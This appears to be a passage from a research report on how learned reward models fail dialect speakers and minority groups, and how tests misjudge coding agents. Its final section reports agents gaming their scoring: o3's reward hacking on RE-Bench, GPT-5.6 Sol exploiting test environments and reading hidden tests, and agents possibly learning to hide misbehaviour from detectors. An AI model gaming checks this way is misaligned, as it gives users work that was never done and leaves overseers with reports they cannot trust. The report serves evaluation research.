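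The second result fails under the paper's own assumptions. Let ε be 0.1, and call the two actions A and B. In the first world, A is better and raters pick the better action 60 per cent of the time. In the second, B is better and raters pick the better action 40 per cent of the time. Raters therefore pick A 60 per cent of the time in both worlds. The majority vote favours A in both, and knowing which contexts are hard doesn't help to tell the worlds apart.

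The labels never distinguish the worlds, so any learner must lose at least γ/2 in one of them, however many labels it collects. The first result is true but misleading, because the formula suggests that more labels could eventually remove the loss.

Both proofs work if raters favour the better action 60 per cent of the time in both worlds. About 230 labels from hard contexts would then reduce the expected loss to 1 per cent of γ. But such feedback is noisy rather than biased, since enough of it gives the right answer, so the repaired theorem no longer applies to biased feedback.

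The paper also argues that stronger optimisation shifts weight towards the hard contexts. Its formula reweights the contexts themselves, but a language model doesn't control which prompts people send. The paper specifies simulations to test the theory but has placeholders instead of results, so it provides no empirical support.

With the error corrected, the model still shows how a proxy can work overall and fail for some cases. Suppose raters usually prefer the worse answer on 5 per cent of prompts and the better one on the rest, and each right answer is worth 1 and each wrong one 0. Optimising a reward model that has learned the raters' majority preference perfectly will achieve 95 per cent of the attainable value overall, but none on those 5 per cent of prompts. Neither more comparisons from the same raters nor a larger reward model will help. The developer needs feedback from someone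 who judges answers to those prompts correctly, which may mean different raters if the original ones don't share the preferences of the people asking.

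## Learned reward models across dialects and groups of people

A reward model can serve a group of people badly because it scores their way of writing inaccurately, even though raters would agree about which answer is better. Better data can correct these errors, but it can't resolve disagreement between groups about which answer is better. A reward model that scores everyone's text accurately can still fail a group that wants different answers from the rest, because a single score can only rank the answers in one order.

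Most research on this subject tests only how the reward model scores fixed texts, which can reveal faults in the proxy. Learning whether optimisation turns those faults into losses for a group requires training a model on the reward, or using the reward to select answers, and then examining the results for each group.

### African American Language

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on African American Language (AAL), a variety of English that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. They started with RewardBench, a public benchmark in which each item has a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. They removed the items about programming, which left 1,843 items, nearly all in standard American English.

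Each item has a matching AAL version, made by applying ten rules that change grammar and ten that change spelling to reflect pronunciation. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" In earlier work, AAL speakers judged at least 91 per cent of each grammar rule's changes acceptable. They rated texts altered by the pronunciation rules 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning, but only 3.01 for sounding natural.

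A reward model gets an item right if it gives the preferred answer the higher score. The 17 models got 78 per cent of items right on average in standard English and 74 per cent in African American Language (AAL). Every model did worse in AAL, by 1 to 7 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In standard English, one model scored a refusal to a question about a PIN above an answer that gave the PIN away, but in AAL it scored the answer higher.

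If one prompt in ten were in African American Language (AAL), the drop would lower the overall accuracy by only 0.4 points. Accuracy also measures only how often the reward model favours the wrong answer, so it doesn't show how much worse those answers were.

Mire and colleagues also compared the scores each model gave to the same answer in AAL and standard English. On the RewardBench items, all 17 models scored the standard English version higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. But on 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, mostly from social media, nine models scored the AAL version significantly higher, six scored the standard English version higher and two showed no significant difference. These texts had no prompts, which made them unusual input for a reward model, but the mixed result suggests that part of the gap on RewardBench came from the unnatural wording of the rule-based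 AAL versions. That wording may also have contributed to the drop in accuracy.

The models also gave higher scores to standard English answers when the prompt was in AAL, so optimising these scores would push a chatbot towards answering AAL speakers in standard English. This is a failure only if those users want answers in AAL. Mire and colleagues cite an experiment by Finch and others in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL less desirable than one that used standard English. The drop in accuracy is therefore better evidence of harm than the gap in scores, although this assumes that translating an item does not change which answer people prefer.

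### Newer tests of dialect, language and social group

*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) tested ten newer reward models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each model scored the same correct answer to a reasoning problem twice, once with the problem in standard English and once with it in AAL. Eight of the ten gave significantly different scores, but the direction depended on the task. On average, the models scored answers higher after standard English for algorithm problems and after AAL for logic and planning problems. The effects were small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation.

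This result is weaker evidence of harm than the drop in accuracy Mire and colleagues found, because Yang changed the prompt and kept the answer the same. Training and best-of-n sampling compare answers to the same prompt, so a reward model could lower every score for an AAL prompt by the same amount without changing which answer scores highest.

Yang's tests of language models give better evidence on whether dialect itself matters. Rewriting the problems in AAL lowered the models' accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, while random character errors and translation into other languages lowered it by 0.04 to 1.2 points. This suggests that unfamiliar spelling alone doesn't explain the difficulty, at least for models that solve problems rather than score answers.

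Reward models also tend to be less accurate outside English. *M-RewardBench* (2024) covers 23 languages and reports a significant gap between English and the others. The models did better in languages with more resources and on better translations, so poor translation may account for part of the gap. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) reports the accuracy of a reward derived from a language model aligned in English: 71 per cent in English, 69 in French, 67 in German, 62 in Russian and 61 in Spanish. The average of 66 per cent is 4 points above the figure for Russian and 5 above the figure for Spanish.

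*mR3* (2025) still described reward models as worse in languages other than English. *CroCo* (2026) reports that two newer models outperform those in the original benchmark across languages, but the gap between languages may remain even if performance has improved in all of them.

An overall bias score near zero can hide opposite biases about social groups. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) evaluates 27 reward models. Leading models favoured sentences that contradict stereotypes about race and religion but favoured stereotypical sentences about gender and profession, and these biases cancelled out in the overall score. The model with the least bias on one dataset had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on another.

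*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) reported that the best reward models were also the fairest. It measured fairness by the difference in average score between groups, and found significant differences in every model. Like Yang's comparison, these differences don't show that a model ranks any group's answers wrongly.

All of these tests of reward models used fixed texts. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, instead examined language models after preference training. They found that training created disparities between English dialects and in how well the models represented opinions from different countries, although it improved performance in several languages. Preference training involves more than the reward, so these disparities can't be attributed to reward-model errors alone.

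A reward meant to help speakers of a dialect can also fail under optimisation. *DiaLLM* (2026) trained language models to write in varieties such as Indian and Australian English, using a reward for grammatical features listed in an atlas of English varieties. For two of the three model families, the training method that raised this reward most produced the fewest dialect markers in a separate analysis. The reward wasn't learned from people's preferences, so the result doesn't show how a learned reward model would behave.

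### When 90 per cent prefer one answer

Suppose that, for a certain prompt, 90 per cent of users prefer answer A and 10 per cent prefer answer B. Each user gets a value of 1 from the answer they prefer and 0 from the other. The raters have the same mix of preferences as the users, and nobody records which group a rater belongs to.

The Bradley–Terry model fits these choices exactly by giving A a lead of log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2 points. Best-of-n sampling then returns A whenever the samples include it. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty approaches the same result as the penalty λ gets smaller. The table shows the ideal solution for a language model that initially gives each answer half the time.

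| Penalty λ | Answers that are A | Value to the 90% | Value to the 10% | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 98.8% | 0.988 | 0.012 | 0.89 |
| 0.25 | 99.98% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

As in the yard of 100 logs, stronger optimisation raises the total and harms the smaller group from the start.

If everyone has to get the same answer, always giving A maximises the total, so the regret is zero. The minority then loses out because of the objective, not because the reward model is a poor proxy for it. If the developer can give different users different answers, the highest possible average is 1, and the proxy-optimal plan achieves 90 per cent overall, 100 per cent for the majority and 0 per cent for the minority.

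The comparisons also don't measure how strongly each group prefers its option. If B were worth 20 to each minority user instead of 1, giving everyone B would have an average value of 2.0, compared with 0.9 for A, but the raters' choices and the fitted reward would stay the same.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity. The paper's example is an imaginary chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of the chatbot's users have high incomes and prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which are American grants for students from low-income families. Training the chatbot with a reward model fitted to users' choices would make it mention the grants less,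 which would slightly help most users but seriously harm those who need the money.

They prove that a reward model fitted in the standard way ranks answers by their *Borda count*, which is the probability that a rater prefers an answer to an alternative, averaged over the alternatives. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a model flexible enough to fit them.

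With two answers, the Borda count always favours the majority's choice, but with three it may not. For example, answer B wins if 60 per cent of raters rank the answers A, B, C and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A, even though the majority prefers A.

| Answer | Preferred to the others by | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% over B, 60% over C | 0.60 |
| B | 40% over A, 100% over C | 0.70 |
| C | 40% over A, 0% over B | 0.20 |

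The reward model ranks B first, although 60 per cent of raters prefer A to B. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known flaw of the Borda count, which can reject an option that beats every other option head to head. If the developer had left C out of the comparisons, A would have won. The choice between A and B therefore depends on which other answers the raters saw.

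Whether B is a good choice depends on values that the rankings don't contain:

| | Majority's values for A, B, C | Minority's values for A, B, C | Average value of A | Average value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 10, 9, 0 | 0, 10, 5 | 6.0 | 9.4 |
| Case 2 | 10, 1, 0 | 0, 2, 1 | 6.0 | 1.4 |

In case 1, the majority loses a tenth of its attainable value if B is chosen, and B is much better overall. In case 2, the majority loses nine-tenths, and B is much worse overall. The comparisons are identical in both cases, so no method that uses only comparisons can be right in both. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this limit applies to preference learning in general. They also show that the fitted ranking matches average value when the hidden context acts like random noise with the same distribution for every answer.

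Hidden context can come from different instructions as well as different people. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which raters had judged one half by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Training data | Accuracy on helpfulness | Jailbreaks where the harmful answer scored higher |
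|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 72.6% | 52.4% |
| Harmlessness only | 49.5% | 3.7% |
| Both | 68.2% | 25.1% |

The combined model was nearly as accurate on helpfulness as the specialised one, but it scored the harmful answer higher on a quarter of the jailbreaks. Developers can identify jailbreak prompts, so these are a subgroup on which the reward model fails. The experiment did not include training a chatbot on any of these rewards.

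One remedy is to have the reward model estimate a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single one. A wide range suggests that hidden context matters. The developer can rank answers by a score near the bottom of the range, so an answer ranks high only if it scores acceptably in nearly every context. With one version of this method, the share of jailbreaks where the harmful answer scored higher fell to 13.4 per cent, and accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2 per cent.

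The method needs no record of who made each choice or why. But it wouldn't help the minority in the 90 to 10 example. Both answers are worthless to at least a tenth of users, so both have the same score at the bottom of the range.

### What happens to the minority in practice

*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compares reward models' scores with the opinions that different social groups gave in surveys. The models tended to favour the same groups' opinions, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. How closely the scores matched opinions depended more on the reward model than on the group. These results again cover only reward models.

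In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tested both a reward model and the language models trained with it. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with different preferences, varied the ratio between the groups and fitted one reward model to all the choices. The table shows the reward model's accuracy in predicting each group's choices. The last column gives the average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the raters.

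| Majority to minority | Majority | Minority | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

At a 10:1 ratio of majority to minority, the reward model's average accuracy, weighted by group size, is about the same as at 1:1, but it predicts the minority's choices less accurately than chance. Chakraborty and colleagues report a lower total of 56.8 per cent at 10:1 because they weight the two groups equally. A developer who tested the model on a typical sample of raters would not notice the problem.

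They then trained Tulu2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on such rewards and had GPT-4 compare its answers from before and after training. A win rate above 50 per cent means that training improved the answers by that group's standards. Each of the three datasets had a different pair of preferences. In each cell below, the majority's win rate comes first.

| Dataset | One reward, 10:1 | One reward, 1:1 | MaxMin |
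|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 55.1% and 45.1% | 56.0% and 52.0% | 57.5% and 60.0% |
| P2 | 54.0% and 46.0% | 53.7% and 54.0% | 54.5% and 56.0% |
| P3 | 56.0% and 45.0% | 55.9% and 52.6% | 57.8% and 55.6% |

When majority raters outnumbered minority raters 10 to 1, training improved the answers for the majority and made them worse for the minority in all three datasets. Win rates weighted by group size were 53 to 55 per cent, so training appeared to work overall. This result, which concerns the behaviour of trained models, matches the timber pattern in direction. The share attained is unknown because nobody measured the best possible answers.

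The evidence is also limited. GPT-4 both simulated the raters and judged the results. Each win rate came from only 50 prompts, so its standard error is about 7 percentage points, and no single minority result is clearly below 50 per cent. The three datasets used the same prompts, so their agreement is less convincing than agreement between three independent tests.

### Training for the worst-off group

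The last column of that table shows the remedy that Chakraborty and colleagues propose. MaxMin-RLHF gives each group its own reward model and looks for the language model that maximises

(the lowest average reward of any group) − β × KL divergence,

where β sets the size of the penalty, as λ did above. The procedure has two stages.

1. Start with a fixed number of reward models. Assign each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices, refit each reward model to its assigned raters, and repeat until the assignments settle.
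2. Calculate the language model's average reward for each group, update the language model to raise the lowest one, and repeat.

In a small test with GPT-2, 80 per cent of the choices in the data favoured positive film reviews and 20 per cent favoured short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin produced reviews that were both positive and short.

With Tulu2-7B, MaxMin raised the minority's win rate by 10 to 15 points compared with a single reward model trained on data with a 10:1 ratio of majority to minority. But Chakraborty and colleagues describe fitting MaxMin's separate reward models to data with groups of equal size, so a single reward model trained at 1:1 is a fairer comparison. Against that baseline, MaxMin raised the worse-off group's win rate by 5.5, 0.8 and 2.9 points, and the average of the two groups by 4.8, 1.4 and 2.4. These gains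 are all smaller than the standard error of a single win rate.

Rewards are also hard to compare across groups because the scores have no natural zero. Shifting all of one group's scores could change which group appears worst off. A developer therefore has to put the scores on a common scale, which the raters' choices don't determine.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Their objective is to minimise

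the highest average loss of any group,

where the loss on a comparison is large if the language model favours the answer the rater rejected. Each training step works as follows:

1. Add the rater's group to the prompt, for instance by naming a country.
2. Draw a comparison and calculate the loss.
3. Increase the weight of that group, by more if the loss is large or the group has little data, and rescale all the weights to add up to 1.
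4. Update the language model in proportion to the group's weight.

Ramesh and colleagues tested this on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using the 2-billion-parameter language model Gemma-2B. For each question, the preferred answer was the most popular one in that country, and the rejected answer was chosen at random from the others. Compared with ordinary training, their method lowered the highest loss of any country, raised the lowest accuracy and narrowed the gap between countries. They report these results mostly in plots, with few exact numbers, so the size of the gain and its effect on the average are hard to judge.

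The method increased the weights of groups 2 and 5, which had started with the lowest accuracy. If the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries, these were Egypt and Japan, which had more data than India and China. In that case, a shortage of data would not explain their low accuracy, and giving small groups more weight would not have corrected it.

This experiment tests only whether a trained model ranks the two given answers correctly. It doesn't test the answers the model would write.

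A group can also have a high loss but a low regret, which is its loss minus the lowest loss achievable for that group. If raters in one country disagree with each other, no model can predict their choices well, and the method may keep increasing that country's weight without being able to reduce its loss. Using regret instead would avoid this, but a developer would have to estimate the lowest achievable loss for each group.

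### The cost to the majority

One objection is that protecting the smallest group can reduce the value for everyone else too much. In the 90 to 10 example, a single max-min policy for all users would give A and B half the time each. The minority's value would rise from 0 to 0.50, but the majority's would fall from 1 to 0.50 and the average from 0.90 to 0.50.

The max-min plan lowers the average much less if a compromise exists. Suppose a third answer, C, is worth 0.8 to everyone. The plan would always give C, so the average would fall only from 0.90 to 0.80. A single fitted reward would still rank A first, because 90 per cent of raters prefer A to C. The short, positive film reviews were a compromise of this kind, which may be why the GPT-2 experiment went so well.

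In the Tulu2-7B experiments, the majority did better under a single reward in three of the nine tests with unequal groups, by about 1 point at most. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their objective may be too cautious and lower average performance. They offer a version with a setting that balances the worst group against the average, but leave open how to choose its value. *MPO* (2025) shows that max-min training is the same problem as standard multi-objective training, which maximises a weighted sum of rewards, but with the least favourable weights instead of fixed ones.

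*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) considers how to divide a limited budget for collecting feedback. It shows that maximising average benefit can leave some groups below an acceptable minimum even when the budget is large enough to bring every group up to it. Suitable weights can correct this. The only dispute in such a case is how much average benefit to give up so that every group reaches the minimum.

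A developer can avoid much of the conflict by giving different groups different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, describe a method that does this even when groups overlap. It keeps a separate set of answer probabilities for each group and answers each user from a weighted mixture of the probabilities for that user's groups. After each comparison, it updates those probabilities and weights.

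They measure the result by *distortion*, the value a group would get from its best fixed set of probabilities divided by the value it actually gets. This is one divided by the share of that best value the group attains.

Their main test used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. The researchers simulated one choice per person from these ratings and evaluated six overlapping groups, defined by features such as age and coffee expertise. The table gives the average distortion of the worst group and the approximate share attained.

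| Method | Worst-group distortion | Share attained |
|---|---|---|
| Group-specific probabilities | 1.08 | 93% |
| Same probabilities for everyone, learned from choices | 1.28 | 78% |
| Each coffee equally likely | 1.12 | 89% |

Learning one set of probabilities for everyone raised the average value across the population compared with picking coffees at random, but lowered it for several groups. For the worst-off group, following the learned plan was worse than having no information, just as cutting for volume was for the large logs. The group-specific method had lower distortion than the other methods in every group and in the population as a whole, so protecting one group did not make another worse off.

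Of the evidence on learned preferences here, this study is the most similar to the timber results, because it uses real people's ratings and measures the value each group gets from the optimised plan. But the plan only chose among four coffees, so the study isn't evidence about a trained language model. The researchers also picked the groups by judgement, partly to include some with unusual preferences, although they measured the losses on separate data.

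### Who belongs to which group

The methods of Brodkey and colleagues and of Ramesh and colleagues, who put the group in the prompt, both require knowing each person's groups during and after training. A developer may not have that information, and may have chosen the wrong groups. For example, if users disagree about whether answers should be short or long, dividing them by country will not separate the two sides.

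MaxMin-RLHF partly avoids this by grouping raters according to their choices. In the experiments, it sorted all the simulated raters correctly within four rounds, but those raters came from two clearly different groups, and the developers told the method to look for two. It also needs several choices from each rater, because a person's preferences are hard to infer from one choice. After training, everyone uses the same language model, so the developer no longer needs to know who belongs to which group. However, users who want opposite answers still get the same compromise.

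## Coding agents rewarded by tests

A *coding agent* is a language model that can read files, edit a program and run commands to complete a programming task. Its developers want software that works and that people can maintain, but they often judge the code by automated tests, which run it and check the results. They can also reward the model during training for passing the tests. The proxy here is a set of checks that somebody wrote, rather than a score learned from people's choices.

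### What a test measures

In an invented example, an agent has to write a function that returns the number of days in a month, and the tests check January, February and April 2025. A function that ignores leap years passes all three tests. It is right for 47 of the 48 months from 2024 to 2027 (97.9 per cent), but wrong for every February in a leap year. As with the 100 logs, a good overall result hides failure on every case in an easily identified group.

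A correctly written test gives the right result for the case it checks, whereas a reward model can misjudge any answer. But the test provides no information about other cases. Most tests give only a pass or a fail, so a clear program and an unreadable one get the same reward if both pass. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that such rewards are too narrow to resist hacking, since very different behaviours can earn the same score. They note that people often assume the opposite because the rewards are objective.

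An agent that tries to do the task may still write code that passes the tests but is incomplete or hard to maintain. An agent can also pass by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task, which is a form of reward hacking.

### How often agents exploit the scoring

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published reward-hacking rates for OpenAI's o3 model in June 2025. On HCAST, a broad set of mostly software tasks, o3 hacked the reward in 8 of 1,087 attempts, or 0.7 per cent. On RE-Bench, a small set of machine-learning research tasks, it did so in 39 of 128 attempts, or 30 per cent. The combined rate is 3.9 per cent, but RE-Bench accounts for 83 per cent of the hacks with only about a tenth of the attempts.

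Hacking rates also varied between tasks within RE-Bench. One task is to speed up a script that trains a model further, while keeping the resulting model almost the same. According to *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, METR found hacking in almost 100 per cent of attempts at this task.

An agent can therefore have a low overall rate of hacking and still hack routinely on some tasks. But these figures measure how often the agent misbehaved, not how much useful work its users lost, so they are closer to a disagreement rate than to a measure of regret.

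The rates are now mainly of historical interest, because newer models have replaced o3. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An unofficial summary, URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, gives a hacking rate of at least 16 per cent among successful attempts at tasks that take eight hours or more. This doesn't show whether hacking has become more or less common since 2025, because the earlier rates also covered failed attempts and short tasks. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* quotes METR's finding that agents "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks".

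### Three time horizons for one model

A few affected attempts can greatly change an overall figure if they fall on the tasks that determine it. METR (2026) found this in June when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, to estimate its *50% time horizon*. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person.

METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a fault in the test environment or used a strategy that the task didn't allow. The detected rate was higher than for any other public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. The estimate depended on how METR treated these attempts:

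| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these estimates robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same attempts.

Suppose an agent attempts 90 tasks shorter than 8 hours and 10 longer than 16 hours. It completes 80 of the short tasks honestly. Of the long ones, it completes 1 honestly, passes 5 by cheating and fails 4.

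| Treatment of cheating | Success on all tasks | Success on long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 81% | 10% |
| Discard | 85% | 20% |
| Count as success | 86% | 60% |

The overall success rate hardly changes, but the success rate on long tasks rises from well below 50% to above it. The estimated time horizon depends on the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%.

None of the three ways of handling cheating reliably measures ability. Counting it as failure may underestimate the agent, which might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the agent with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts leaves too little evidence about the tasks where cheating was common, and left METR with no data for several long, informative tasks.

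METR still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

### Passing the tests and passing human review

Code can also fall short when the agent doesn't cheat. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared tests with human review on 18 real issues (requests to fix a fault or add a feature) from two large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, attempted the issues without seeing the tests, which developers had written for their own solutions.

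The agent passed all the tests in 38 per cent of attempts, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions and judged that none could be *merged*, or added to the project, without substantial extra work.

Only 4 of the 15 submissions passed the tests, and one of these still failed to implement the core function correctly. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, and three had problems with formatting or similar conventions. Apart from faults in the core function, these problems were about as common in submissions that passed as in those that failed.

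Passing the tests was still informative, since METR estimated that the passing submissions would take an average of 26 minutes to fix, and its figures imply about 48 minutes for the others. The original developers took an average of 1.3 hours to complete the issues. But four submissions are too few for reliable rates, and the estimates came from METR staff rather than the projects' maintainers.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports a larger comparison, in which four maintainers reviewed changes to their own projects. The issues came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from 12 Python projects. Five models from 2024 and 2025 wrote 296 of the changes, covering 95 issues in three projects, and 265 of these had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know which changes came from people and which from AI.

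METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of these, so METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 68 per cent to allow for rejections that were not the agents' fault. After this adjustment, the agents' test scores were on average 24 percentage points higher than their acceptance rates, and roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

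Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. This implies that the maintainers would have accepted about 37 per cent of the AI changes that passed, compared with 68 per cent of the human ones. Their reasons for rejecting changes included poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program and failure to fix the original issue.

The comparison does not show that agents are unable to write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and could not respond to comments, whereas human developers usually can. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better. However, METR made approval easier for the agents by telling the maintainers to ignore the usual requirement that a change include tests.

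These results differ from the timber pattern because the overall result is also poor. They don't measure regret, but METR's data would allow a rough estimate because five models attempted the same issues. For each issue, someone could check whether the maintainers accepted one passing change and rejected another. The tests can't distinguish between two changes that both pass, so a developer relying on them would have to choose at random.

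Neither study trained an agent on the tests, so they can't show whether acceptance rises and then falls with more training, as the gold reward did in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

### Tests that reject correct solutions

Tests can also fail code that works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 issues from the benchmark that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each issue. OpenAI concluded that 59.4 per cent, or 82 issues, had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions:

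| Flaw | Issues |
|---|---|
| The tests require details of the code that the description doesn't mention | 49 |
| The tests check for functions that the description doesn't request | 26 |
| Other | 7 |

In one case, the tests required a function with a particular name that wasn't in the description, so a working solution that used another name would fail. In another case, the original developers had fixed three faults at once, and the tests covered all three even though the description covered only one.

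The 82 issues make up 16.4 per cent of the benchmark. If no agent could pass them, the maximum score would be 83.6 per cent, and the best models had already reached 80.9 per cent. However, GPT-5.2 solved 31 issues that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of these, its reasoning referred to a feature from a later version of the software. OpenAI found that every model it checked had been trained on some of the benchmark's issues or solutions. Flawed tests can therefore reward an agent for remembering the original solution.

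The figure of 59.4 per cent applies only to issues that o3 often failed, where flawed tests are more likely. METR found a much lower rate when maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. The maintainers would have merged a failed change for only one issue, though with so few issues the true rate could be as high as about 19 per cent. The rates also differ in what they measure, because OpenAI looked for tests that reject working code, whereas METR looked for rejected code that maintainers would accept, and maintainers may not accept code that works.

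OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents and a researcher reviewed these and judged 200 broken, while software engineers judged 249 broken. Some tasks had tests that were too strict, and others had tests so lenient that an incomplete solution could pass.

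The best score on these tasks had reached 80.3 per cent, or about 587 tasks. The engineers judged only 482 tasks to be sound, so the best model passed at least 105 broken ones. They named lenient tests as the main fault in about 69 tasks, so at least 36 of those 105 passes were on tasks with a different main fault. The model's code may have happened to meet the missing requirements, or it may have reproduced the original solutions from memory, but the totals don't show which.

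The audits are probably better at finding strict tests than lenient ones. The first audit covered only issues that o3 often failed, and the filter in the second used records of failed attempts. A test so lenient that every model passes it produces no failures to investigate.

### Which tasks are affected

METR suggested in 2025 that hacking was more common on RE-Bench because the agent could see how the task was scored. But RE-Bench tasks are also difficult and require the agent to improve a numerical score as far as possible. Any of these features could explain the higher rate.

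*Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* found a similar rate on GSO, a benchmark in which agents try to make software run faster. GPT-5 judged each solution several times, and by majority vote it classed about 30 per cent as hacks. The researchers had tuned this detector by checking hundreds of cases themselves. GSO also combines a demanding task with a number to improve, so the result can't be used to distinguish between the two explanations.

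Hiding the tests helps but is not complete protection, because the agent may still reach scoring information that nobody intended to show it. In METR's 2025 study of 18 issues, the agent couldn't see the tests, and METR found no solutions written to fit particular test cases. But METR had to exclude several attempts in which the agent found the original developers' solution online. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes obtained information about hidden tests from the test environment.

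How often an agent hacks a task also depends on the model and the prompt. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* tested five models in four scenarios and found that o3 hacked most, often even when told not to. Small changes in wording also affected the results.

To identify the cause, researchers could give agents four versions of each task, with scoring that is either visible or hidden and either numerical or pass/fail. They could then repeat the comparison for short and long tasks. None of these studies varied the features separately.

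Other features probably predict where tests and human reviewers disagree about honest work. METR notes that the two projects in its 2025 study are large and have strict standards, so tests may be a better guide in projects with looser standards for documentation and style. In the later study, the adjusted gap was 18 points for the scikit-learn project and 23 for Sphinx. This 5-point difference has a standard error of about 6, so it could easily be due to chance.

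### Whether better tests solve the problem

In the calendar example, adding a test for February 2024 would expose the function that ignores leap years. The agent could then write a function that treats every fourth year as a leap year and passes all the tests. It would still be wrong for February 2100, because 2100 is not a leap year. The extra test would have moved the failure to a much smaller group of months, only 3 out of 4,800 over 400 years.

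If code has to pass every test, adding a test can't admit a program that the old set rejected. But it can exclude correct programs. Suppose an agent writes 60 correct programs and 40 incorrect ones, and a developer adds a test that is too strict:

| | Original tests | With the extra test |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs that pass | 60 | 30 |
| Incorrect programs that pass | 20 | 5 |
| Share of passing programs that are correct | 75% | 86% |

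The programs that pass are now more reliable, but the developer has lost half of the correct ones. If these tests were the reward in training, the agent would also learn to satisfy the unnecessary requirement.

Some qualities, such as clear documentation, are hard to test automatically. METR suggests that a language model might judge them, but this would bring back the problems of learned rewards. Wang and colleagues warn that an agent trained on an AI judge's scores can learn to exploit the judge's blind spots. Combining tests with a judge could still reduce the total loss, but developers would need human reviews to find the remaining errors.

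Penalising detected hacks in training has a similar weakness, because an agent can raise its reward either by hacking less or by avoiding detection. METR says it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, since they might have learned to hide it. One safeguard is to have people review a random sample of passing solutions from each kind of task, including the kinds that every agent passes, and to keep their verdicts out of training.
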